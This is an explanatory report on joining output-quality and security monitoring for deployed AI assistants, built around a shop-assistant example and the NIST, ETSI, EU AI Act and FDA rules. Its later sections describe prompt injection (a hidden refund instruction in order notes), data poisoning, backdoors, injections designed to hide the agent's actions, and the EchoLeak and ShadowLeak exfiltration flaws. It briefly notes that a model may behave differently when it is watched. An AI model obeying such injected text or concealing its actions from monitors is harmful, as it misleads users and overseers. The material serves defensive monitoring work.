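# Combining output-quality monitoring with cyber security monitoring for deployed AI models

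## What quality monitoring and security monitoring each watch

Organisations usually keep monitoring an AI model after they deploy it. Output-quality monitoring repeatedly checks whether the model's outputs remain correct, useful and as intended. Security monitoring repeatedly checks whether someone is attacking, tampering with or misusing the system. Different teams often do the two jobs, although an attack can be mistaken for an ordinary decline in quality, or an ordinary fault for an attack.

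### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances runs a customer-service assistant on its website, using a language model that it pays another company to access. That company is the provider (the organisation that develops or serves the model), and the shop is the deployer (the organisation that runs the model in its own product or work).

A customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether she can return a coffee machine she has already opened. Serving software, the ordinary code around the model, receives her question and searches the retrieval store, which holds company documents such as the returns policy, product manuals and several years of help articles. It then passes the model the best-matching passages, her question and a system prompt containing the shop staff's standing instructions on tone and on what the assistant may promise. Settings determine which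 version of the model responds and how long its replies can be. The model then writes a reply or calls one of two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds of up to £50.

The model is one component among several, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) points out in its review of 136 papers. Any of the other components can change the reply without any change to the model, for example when a manager edits the returns policy, an engineer shortens the system prompt, or the order tool starts to return errors. Sculley and colleagues, writing from experience at Google, described this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an engineer changing one default value from 0 to -1, which can drastically alter how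 a whole system behaves. An attacker can also interfere with any of these components.

### What each kind of monitoring measures

Quality monitoring and security monitoring both start from telemetry, the records that a running system emits: prompts, outputs, tool calls, timings and account identifiers. They use those records to answer different questions.

To score replies for quality, the shop's staff need ground truth, meaning the correct answers. For the coffee machine, the answer is in the returns policy. For a customer whose dishwasher leaks, the right diagnosis may not be known until a technician visits two weeks later, and the technician may never pass it on to whoever scores the replies. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar range, from online advertising, where correct labels arrive almost at once,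 to medical imaging, where experts have to produce them slowly and sometimes disagree.

When ground truth is missing, staff use substitutes. They can repeatedly run reference prompts, a fixed set of test inputs, on the live system to see whether its behaviour has changed. They can use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. They can also track simple statistics that don't measure correctness, such as the length of replies or the share of questions about delivery. To tell whether any of these measurements has changed, staff must compare it with a baseline, which is a record of the system's normal behaviour.

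A departure from the baseline may be a sign of drift, a change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the relation between inputs and right answers. If the shop starts to sell air fryers, customers ask new questions, and the distribution of questions, *p(x)*, shifts. Engineers call this data drift. If the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, customers ask the same questions as before, but the right answer about returns changes. This is concept drift, a shift in *p(y|x)*, the distribution of right answers *y* given a question *x*. Staff can detect the air-fryer shift by comparing last week's questions with the baseline, but they can't detect the shorter returns period from the questions alone, because those haven't changed.

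Drift tests are also limited for security purposes because they show only whether two samples of data plausibly come from the same distribution, not why they differ. Klaise and colleagues single out "malicious data drift" as especially important because it seriously harms a model's performance. Naveed and colleagues include adversarial inputs, along with novel questions and noise, in the data that fall outside a model's training distribution. A quality team can therefore detect an attack without recognizing it as one.

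Security staff start with who did what. They ask, for example, which account edited the returns policy last night, why the refund tool ran ninety times in an hour, and whether one customer really sent 40,000 questions. They can investigate all this without knowing whether any reply was correct. They also work from a baseline of normal activity. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American non-profit MITRE, advises learning how users and services typically behave.

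A baseline is reliable only if the system was sound when someone recorded it. If an attacker had already altered the help articles, the baseline will count the altered answers as normal. Teams therefore need a known good state, which is a saved version of the model, data, prompts and settings that they can restore and believe nobody has tampered with.

### Why the work went to different teams

Quality monitoring for AI grew out of software engineering. By 2008 software developers were adopting DevOps, which builds testing and monitoring into the whole process of writing and releasing code (Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, 2026). Machine learning operations, or MLOps, applied the same approach to systems that learn from data. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran such systems, in applications that included chatbots, autonomous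 vehicles and finance. The engineers took turns on call, checked incoming data, wrote rules to block incorrect outputs and retrained models on a schedule. They also described alert fatigue, which sets in when a system raises more alarms than people can take seriously. MLOps engineers are mainly responsible for monitoring, according to *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024), though site reliability engineers and others use the same data.

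Security monitoring is based in the security operations centre, which MITRE defines as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. *The Evolution of Security Operations and Strategies for Building an Effective SOC* (Kaliyaperumal, 2021) begins its history of these centres with network operations centres, whose staff mainly worked to keep networks available. Governments and defence organisations set up the first security centres to deal with virus alerts and intrusions, and banks and large companies followed after 2000. Between 2007 and 2013, security teams began using software that collects logs from across an organisation and raises alarms based on rules. The centre most often reports to the chief information officer or the chief information security officer.

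The data and the pace of work differ accordingly. Security analysts monitor logs from laptops, servers and networks in real time, around the clock. Data scientists may have to wait for labels, and they need enough cases for a statistical comparison. One practitioner told Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, that their team compared current data with data from a month earlier, and an intruder can do a great deal in that time.

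Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers to find out why companies rarely defended their models against attack. Some tracked accuracy in production and others did not monitor their models at all, but none watched for attacks on the models. A data scientist in banking said that the company's security team and the data scientists "live in two different sets of worlds", but still counted on that team as the first line of defence against attacks on models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of 28 organisations, many security analysts expected popular machine-learning software to already be secure against manipulation, and only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

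This evidence comes from a small number of interviews and is ageing. Mink and colleagues recruited their interviewees through a freelancing site, and most built forecasting or classification models, which are simpler than an assistant with a refund tool. The interviews show how each side came to rely on the other, but not how common the split is today. Researchers are still proposing ways to build security into every stage of MLOps, as in *SecMLOps* (2026), so the gap seems unlikely to have closed by itself.

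### The NIST map of monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues on AI monitoring as a whole. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees from the NIST AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted attendees' comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The table lists the categories, each with an example from the shop's assistant.

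| Category | What people want to know | Example from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it find the current returns policy and call the right tool? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Do replies still arrive within a few seconds? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand the replies and find them useful? |
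| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Is anyone altering documents or abusing refunds? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and directives? | Does the shop store conversations lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of customers fare worse than others? |

Rao and colleagues meant the categories to be largely exclusive, but they acknowledge in a footnote that some ambiguity and overlap remain. Output quality, for example, falls under two categories. Functionality includes whether the system works as intended, while human factors includes the production of "high-quality outputs". If the assistant quotes the wrong returns period, that is a functionality fault, whereas quoting the right period in a paragraph that nobody can follow is a human factors fault. If the period is wrong because an intruder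 changed the document, it is also a security problem.

Attendees and papers described many difficulties with monitoring functionality. Teams lack systematic ways to compare models. They also lack agreed baselines and thresholds, so it is unclear how large a deviation should trigger a review. They struggle to detect drift and degradation, and they lack good ground-truth datasets. Tracking performance over long periods also takes a lot of work.

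The only challenge listed as specific to security is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the model itself, which might behave differently when someone is monitoring it. The list does not include outsiders who plant documents or abuse tools, although they are the more obvious worry for a shop. Rao and colleagues placed many other security problems, such as poor arrangements for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, among the challenges that all six categories share. One attendee asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?"

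The report draws on workshop notes and on papers that appeared by June 2025, so it is a good guide to what practitioners find hard but not to how often their monitoring fails. It sets no duties, unlike the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which does so for the security of AI systems. Its stated main contribution is identifying and documenting challenges. It offers no method for joining the categories, so a team that gets a functionality alarm and a security alarm on the same afternoon will not learn from the report how to interpret them together.

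### Four cases

A model's output quality can fall or hold steady whether or not someone is attacking it, so a team that monitors both can face any of four situations.

| | Nobody is attacking | Someone is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quality falls | An outdated help article | False instructions in the help articles |
| Measured quality holds | A busy holiday sale | A hidden instruction that triggers refunds |

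Quality can fall without an attack. For example, the shop cuts its returns period to 14 days and updates the policy, but an old help article giving the period as 30 days stays in the retrieval store. The assistant sometimes finds the old article and tells customers they have 30 days. Complaints rise over the following weeks, but the security logs contain nothing unusual.

Now suppose an intruder steals a contractor's password and rewrites forty help articles to give wrong instructions for descaling coffee machines. This is data poisoning, which means planting data in training sets, feedback, memory or document stores to change what a model does. The attack lowers quality, and in the replies it looks just like the outdated article, since in both cases the assistant repeats a document that is wrong. A model judge could give both failures the same score. To tell them apart, the shop has to check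 the security team's records of who edited the articles, when, and from where.

An attack can also leave measured quality unchanged. Suppose a customer writes a sentence in the delivery-notes field of an order, telling the model to issue a refund. When the order tool returns the notes, the model follows the instruction and refunds £50, then answers the customer's question about delivery politely and correctly. Staff who score only the text of replies will give this reply full marks. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as it does in this example.

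Measured quality can also hold steady while some outputs are bad. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so reference prompts without the trigger will produce normal answers. In model extraction, someone copies a model's abilities or parameters by querying it many times (also called distillation when the outputs train another model), and every answer may be excellent. Mink and colleagues expect ordinary performance monitoring to have a chance of exposing attacks that change performance markedly or involve repeated queries, but to miss subtler ones. Even when monitoring does expose an attack through a drop in performance, the harm has already begun.

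In the remaining case, quality holds and nobody is attacking. This is the assistant's situation on most days, but alarms can still go off. During a holiday sale, traffic triples and thousands of new accounts send short, similar questions about delivery. The questions no longer match the baseline, so the quality team gets a drift alert, while the security team gets one for unusual volume. The sale caused both alerts, though together they could be mistaken for confirmation of an attack. The weight to give two simultaneous alerts depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases, with or without an alarm, that are attacks. When that share is low, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. According to Kaliyaperumal, analysts in security centres spent more than half their effort on false positives.

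## Who has to monitor, and what the rules require

A deployer's monitoring duties depend on its system's purpose and the standards it has agreed to follow. The standard that most directly combines output-quality monitoring with cyber security monitoring is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard is not a law, but an organisation that claims to conform to it, for example in a contract, has to meet its requirements.

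### One clause for both jobs

The ETSI standard assigns tasks by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators deploy or maintain one. The company that supplies the shop's model is a Developer. The shop is a System Operator, and arguably a Developer too because its engineers built a system around the model. Principle 12 of the standard, on monitoring a system's behaviour, has four provisions.

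| Provision | Who | Force | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.2-1 | System Operators | shall | Log what the system and its users do, to support security compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities |
| 5.4.2-2 | System Operators | should | Analyse the logs to check that outputs are still as desired, and to find anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour |
| 5.4.2-3 | System Operators and Developers | should | Monitor the system's internal states where this could help against security threats |
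| 5.4.2-4 | System Operators and Developers | should | Monitor performance over time for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security |

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so only logging is mandatory in this clause. The shop could meet the requirement by recording every login, document edit and refund, even if nobody read the records. The mandatory log also suits security monitoring better than quality monitoring, because it covers actions and need not include the text of the assistant's replies. Without that text, or at least a score for each reply, staff can't check whether the outputs are still as desired.

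The second provision combines quality and security monitoring by listing both data drift and data poisoning as possible causes of unexpected behaviour. Whoever analyses the logs therefore has to consider both. The fourth provision also links them, by treating a change in performance as a possible security matter. Neither provision sets a threshold or a frequency, or gives a method for telling an attack from a fault.

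Other requirements in the standard make monitoring easier. Developers must keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts. Developers and System Operators must re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, and must maintain and test an incident management plan. An organization that meets these requirements can at least look up what changed before an alarm and compare the model's current results with earlier ones.

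The wording of Principle 12 comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code with the same four provisions. The government consulted on the plan in summer 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed it. ETSI issued a first version as a technical specification in April 2025, then turned it into the European standard.

The government also promised to update the Code to mirror ETSI's text. In January 2026 the British technology trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update would come soon. In May 2026 the web page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still listed no change since its publication on 31 January 2025. The delay matters little for monitoring, since the four provisions already match, but it matters more for contractors, because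 ETSI's definition of a System Operator explicitly includes a company that only maintains a system and the Code's does not.

### Example measures from the British guide

The government commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. The guide gives example measures for four kinds of system. One is a chatbot built on another company's model, such as a small retailer's assistant for product recommendations and order tracking, which is similar to the shop's. The table compares the chatbot with two of the others, a fraud detector that a company trains and hosts itself and a provider that sells access to its own language model.

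| Task | Chatbot on another company's model | Fraud detector | Language-model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Timestamps, session identifiers, response times | Access attempts, predictions, flagged transactions | Fine-tuning, model releases, usage metadata |
| Analysing logs | Trends in failed replies and in customers passed to a human | Signs of poisoning or drift | Unusual patterns of use, such as repeated requests on sensitive topics |
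| Internal states | No action | Weight the model gives to features such as location | Model weights, in critical uses only |
| Performance | User feedback, share of conversations that need a human | Prediction accuracy, usage spikes | Automated comparison with trusted datasets, fact-checking |
| Drift | No action | Statistical tests on transactions | New jargon and emojis that could slip past content filters |

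The fraud detector shows most clearly how one alert can serve both quality and security monitoring. When the model suddenly flags an unusually high number of transactions, the alert prompts staff to investigate whether the input data has changed, the model has drifted, or an adversary is responsible. They don't have to decide beforehand whether the problem belongs to the quality team or the security team.

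The chatbot measures are less extensive. Sotiropoulos advises against logging full prompts and replies unless staff anonymise them or need them for troubleshooting, and suggests keeping the metadata in encrypted storage for a year, accessible only to authorised staff. This protects customers' privacy but leaves the shop with only indirect signs of quality, such as how often customers ask for a human. Those signs would not reveal the refund attack described earlier. A log of tool calls would show the refund, but staff would need the text of the delivery notes to find out why the assistant issued it.

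Taking no action on internal states is reasonable for the chatbot, because another company runs the model. Taking no action on drift because user prompts do not train the model is harder to justify, since drift can happen without training, as it did with the shop's air fryers and shorter returns period. The measures are only examples, and a deployer with a retrieval store would do better to follow ETSI's recommendation and look for drift.

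### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but most of its monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. An assistant that answers questions about coffee machines would not normally count as high-risk, but a model that the shop used to rank job applicants for a new branch in Dublin would.

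The Act also uses "provider" more broadly than this discussion has so far. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that puts its own name on a chatbot can be the provider of that *system*, even if it buys access to the model, and must make sure people know they are talking to an AI. That transparency duty has applied since 2 August 2026. ETSI notes that System Operators can be deployers under the Act, and can become providers if they change the system. The shop should therefore work out its legal role for each system before it divides up the monitoring.

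Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security, and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout its life. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults, and cyber security includes resilience to attempts by outsiders to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. A recruitment model that starts to reject good applicants could fall short of Article 15 because of an ordinary fault, an attack, or both.

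The other articles supply the records and divide the work:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically. The logs have to help people identify risks, and they have to support monitoring by both provider and deployer.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.
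- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, in order to check that it still complies with the Act's requirements.
- **Article 73** requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the gravest cases.

Under Article 72, providers check compliance with requirements that include Article 15, so their monitoring has to cover both accuracy and cyber security. The Act doesn't require one team to do both, or anyone to compare the results. If an incident's outcome is grave enough, providers must report it as a serious incident, whether the cause was a malfunction or an attack. Before informing the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which complicates any plan to restore a known good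 state immediately.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed some of these duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most high-risk obligations were due to apply. The sections containing Articles 12, 15 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, outside the postponed sections. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are postponed, so both articles will probably take practical effect on the same dates.

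The new dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules cover systems that public authorities use. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow a Commission template for their monitoring plans. This gives them more freedom to design a joint plan for output quality and cyber security, but they no longer have a common model to copy.

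Providers that follow a standard listed for the EU AI Act in the EU's Official Journal can presume that they meet the corresponding duties. ETSI EN 304 223 cites the Act only as an informative reference, so providers shouldn't treat conformity with that standard as proof of compliance with Article 15.

### Medical devices in the United States, and plans in Britain

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Its cyber security section lists performance drift alongside data poisoning and model evasion (crafting inputs to deceive a model). Drift here means that someone deliberately changes the underlying distribution of the data to degrade the model's performance. Elsewhere in the draft, the FDA treats changes in patients or equipment as ordinary reasons for performance to decline after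 a device goes on sale, and recommends that manufacturers plan to monitor for such declines.

A device that looks for tumours in scans might begin to miss more of them because a hospital has bought a new scanner, or because an intruder is altering images on their way to the model. Accuracy could fall by the same amount in both cases, so the manufacturer would need records from the scanner and the network, as well as the diagnoses, to tell the causes apart.

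The FDA issued the guidance as a draft for comment, not for implementation, and even its final guidance generally only makes recommendations. A separate statute requires manufacturers of connected devices that meet its definition of a "cyber device" to submit a plan for monitoring and addressing vulnerabilities after sale. As in ETSI's Principle 12, the security task is mandatory, but the explicit link to drift is only recommended.

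Britain is considering further rules. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government said it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government then tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, with details to follow in secondary legislation. A near miss in the shop might be a hidden refund instruction that the assistant ignored. The reply would be correct and the shop would lose no money, so staff would find out only if they looked for the attempt.

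### What the provider and the deployer can each see

An organisation can carry out a task assigned by a law or standard only if it has the right data. The shop's provider serves many customers, so it can notice one group of accounts sending similar queries through dozens of businesses, or the same malicious instruction turning up in several companies' documents. It knows when it has changed the model, and it can examine the model's internal states. How much text it can inspect depends on its contracts, since some customers don't allow it to keep their prompts.

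The provider usually can't tell whether an answer was right. For example, a reply that gives the old returns period looks normal to anyone outside the shop. The shop knows its current policy, who edited the help articles, what the refund tool did, which customers complained and what the technician found when he opened the dishwasher. But it can't see inside the model, and it may see only a small part of an attack spread across many businesses.

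A third organisation may run the computers. ETSI has published a separate specification, TS 104 033, for platforms that host AI applications. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), such a platform should detect attacks on running models and store AI-related logs securely. Its operator can notice interference with the hardware or stored model files, which the shop could not detect from its complaints or document history.

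The provider and the shop therefore need to share information with each other. If replies about delivery suddenly get worse on the day the provider releases a new model version, the shop needs to know about the release before it spends two days looking for an intruder. If the shop finds an instruction hidden in an order and tells the provider, the provider may be able to look for the same text elsewhere. ETSI recommends that Developers help System Operators evaluate model changes, for instance through preview access and versioned interfaces, and requires Developers to tell System Operators about security threats that the Developers can't resolve. Principle 12 doesn't require them to share what they find in day-to-day monitoring.

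The shop can close part of this gap by contract. It could require notice of model changes, a version identifier with every reply, a named security contact and a time limit for answering questions about suspicious traffic. A small shop has little power to negotiate with a large provider, so it may have to choose among the terms on offer. If it ran an openly available model on its own servers, it would have access to the model's internals, but it would take on the provider's work and lose the benefit of the provider's view across other customers.

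### Three ways to organise the work

None of these rules specifies how an organisation should divide monitoring among its staff. The organisation can keep two teams and link their records, give both teams a shared store of data, or put one team in charge of all monitoring. We can compare these arrangements by looking at how the shop would handle the poisoned help articles on descaling coffee machines.

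The quality team keeps scored replies, and the security team keeps records of logins and document edits. Both use the same identifiers for conversations, accounts and document versions. When the quality team finds a wrong answer about descaling, it sends the article's identifier to a security analyst, who looks up the edit and finds that it came from the contractor's stolen account.

This is the easiest change for an organisation that already has two teams, and it exposes the least data. The quality team doesn't need to see staff logins, and most security analysts don't need to read customers' conversations. But someone has to suspect a connection before asking. If the quality team assumes that the article is out of date, it will correct the text and leave the intruder's access intact. The teams also can't match their records if one side deletes its own too early. If complaints take six weeks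 to accumulate and the security team keeps its logs for only 30 days, the complaints are of little help in tracing an edit.

The quality and security teams can send their records to a shared data store while each keeps its own alarms and specialists. The shop can then run a query that lists recent document edits whenever answers on a topic get worse. If one account made forty edits in a night, those edits would appear beside the drop in scores for answers about descaling, without anyone having to request them.

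Combined monitoring creates a store of customers' conversations, account details and staff activity that would interest an intruder. An attacker who could alter it might hide evidence from both teams at once. The shop can reduce these risks by letting quality staff see replies with names removed, letting security staff see account activity, and recording each time someone opens the full text. But redaction can remove useful evidence. Delivery notes often contain addresses, so a filter might remove the entire field, including the instruction to the assistant to issue a refund. A few people therefore need a controlled way to recover the original. The two teams must also agree who responds when an alarm could belong to either.

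One team can run both kinds of monitoring through one pipeline, collecting the records, setting the alarms and investigating them. The person who notices the wrong descaling advice can then go straight to the edit history. This suits a small company where the same three engineers would receive every alarm anyway. It also makes it less likely that each side will assume the other is watching, as some of the data scientists whom Mink and colleagues interviewed did.

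Combining the two kinds of monitoring also requires people who understand both statistical evaluation and intrusion, or at least a team with both kinds of specialist. Urgent security alerts may crowd out slow work such as checking whether replies about dishwashers have become less accurate over three months. The team has the widest access to sensitive logs, and if its members also edit the prompts and documents, they are checking their own changes. One compromised administrator account could silence every alarm. A larger organisation would want someone outside the team to review access and keep a protected copy of the most important logs.

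For the shop, shared identifiers are a sensible first step because the other two arrangements also need them. The refund tool is a good reason to build a shared store as well, since an attack on the tool can cost money while every reply still looks fine. Merging the teams makes most sense where they already have nearly the same members. In a bank or hospital, where conversations are more sensitive and there are more specialists, two teams with a tightly controlled shared store will usually be easier to defend.

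## Threats that change what the model produces

An attacker can change the shop assistant's replies by sending it messages, by altering the documents, notes or training data it relies on, or by altering the model, its system prompt or its settings. Some of these attacks affect so few replies that staff doing ordinary quality checks would rarely see an affected one.

Public catalogues help a team check that it hasn't overlooked a type of attack. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, has sections on evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. Evasion and poisoning change what a model produces, whereas privacy attacks and misuse often leave the outputs looking normal. The software-security non-profit OWASP (2026) lists ten risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first. SC Media reports that the other nine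 include poisoned data and models, and weaknesses in retrieval stores.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues attackers' techniques and rates the evidence for each. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Much of the published evidence on attacks that change outputs comes from research and exercises, so it is a better guide to what attackers could do than to how often they do it.

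### Broad and narrow attacks

Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 customers a week and gets 95% of its replies right. Staff score a random sample of 400 replies, so they expect about 20 errors. If an intruder rewrote the system prompt and accuracy fell to 85% on every subject, the sample would contain about 60. The standard error of the sample, √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), is about 1.1 percentage points, so staff would almost certainly notice a fall of 10 points.

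Suppose the intruder instead rewrites one help article, and only 20 of the 10,000 customers ask about its subject. Even if all 20 get a wrong answer, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.2 percentage points, well within the sample's ordinary variation. The sample has a 44% chance of containing none of those 20 replies. If it contains one, staff see one more error than the usual 20.

If an attack affects a share *f* of replies and lowers accuracy on those replies by *d*, average accuracy falls by *f* × *d*, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden keeps *f* small. Scoring each subject separately helps, because accuracy on the poisoned subject would drop from about 95% to zero. However, staff would have to divide the subjects finely enough and score enough replies on each.

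### Direct prompt injection

The model receives its system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's message as one continuous text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this arrangement, because many applications cannot reliably separate instructions from information.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might claim to be a manager testing the refund tool and tell the assistant to ignore the returns limit. If the attack works, the reply may contain a promise that the policy forbids, a passage from the system prompt or an abrupt change of subject. The conversation log records the customer's message, and the tool log records any refund. Security staff may also find dozens of earlier attempts from the same account, all of which the assistant refused.

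Ordinary quality checks will often miss a direct injection, since it affects one conversation and the customer who gains from it won't complain. A model judge can catch a promise that the policy forbids if it receives the policy and the whole conversation. A judge that scores only tone and helpfulness may score a reply that makes such a promise higher than the correct reply.

Users can cause prompt injections by accident. OWASP's definition, as given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, whether it comes from a malicious person or a legitimate user. For example, a customer could trigger one by pasting in a long email from a supplier that contains instructions she never read.

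The base rate of these attacks is hard to estimate. Practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list for the third year running, but it would not make the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. Victims may also not notice an attack. A low number of public incidents is therefore weak evidence that a particular assistant is safe, but a ranking based on practitioners' opinions doesn't measure the risk either.

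### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect injection, such as the refund instruction in the delivery notes, the attacker doesn't need an account with the assistant, and the user may be an innocent employee or customer.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to find out how often such attacks succeed without leaving a sign in the reply. They set up 41 scenarios in which agents (models that act through tools) handled everyday data such as emails, worked on software, or operated a computer through its screen. Participants wrote part of the content that the agent would read, such as an email. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent both carry out a specified harmful action and hide it in the final answer. A program checked the action, and a model judge scored the answer for concealment. In one scenario,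 a user asked an assistant to look for urgent emails, and a successful attack made it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that attackers who keep trying will keep succeeding. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance each time would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tests agents in working software environments, also concludes that the main danger of indirect injection is its persistence and scale.

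A shop can't estimate its own risk from these percentages. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But they also counted every trial run, which lowers the rates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 50–80% of the time. The competition also used models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. But its design exposes a lasting weakness in quality monitoring, because staff who score only the final answer are checking the part that the attacker has tried to make look normal.

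Khodayari and colleagues looked for injections already on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases, added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the main search, about eight addresses in a million contained an injection. The most common instruction was to return random numbers, and others were to write an editorial or send the user to a different site. An assistant that followed them would produce nonsense or an odd recommendation, which quality staff could notice.

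Most models ignored the instructions. In 5,200 tests on summarising web pages, smaller models obeyed them up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the text kept the page's structure. An engineer who changes how the shop's software converts web pages could therefore make the assistant more vulnerable even if the attacks stay the same.

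About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. An investigator who opens the page may see nothing wrong, so they need a copy of the text that the model received. Searching that text for suspicious phrases isn't enough to identify an attack, because tutorials and news articles contain the same phrases. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only about half of their 31,206 matches. Their search would also have missed injections in unfamiliar wording, so their count is a minimum.

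### The EchoLeak flaw

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files, by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded like a request to a colleague. When the employee later asked about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. It put confidential details into a link in its answer, and the employee's software loaded the link automatically, which sent the details to an outside server.

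The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee might have noticed only what looked like a broken image. The rest of the answer could still be accurate and useful, and a judge that scored the visible text would probably not mark it down. Better evidence would come from the record of what Copilot retrieved, where a stranger's email appeared beside confidential files, and from the address of the outgoing request.

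Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI system in commercial use, but on MITRE's scale it was a demonstration rather than a real incident. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, that an attacker could exploit in a similar way with a malicious email, though the user had to click a link.

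A related flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent collect data from the inbox and send it to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that because the request left from the provider's servers, it might not appear in records from the user's browser or the company's computers. A deployer with good security logs could still need the provider's records to find the theft.

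### Poisoned retrieval stores

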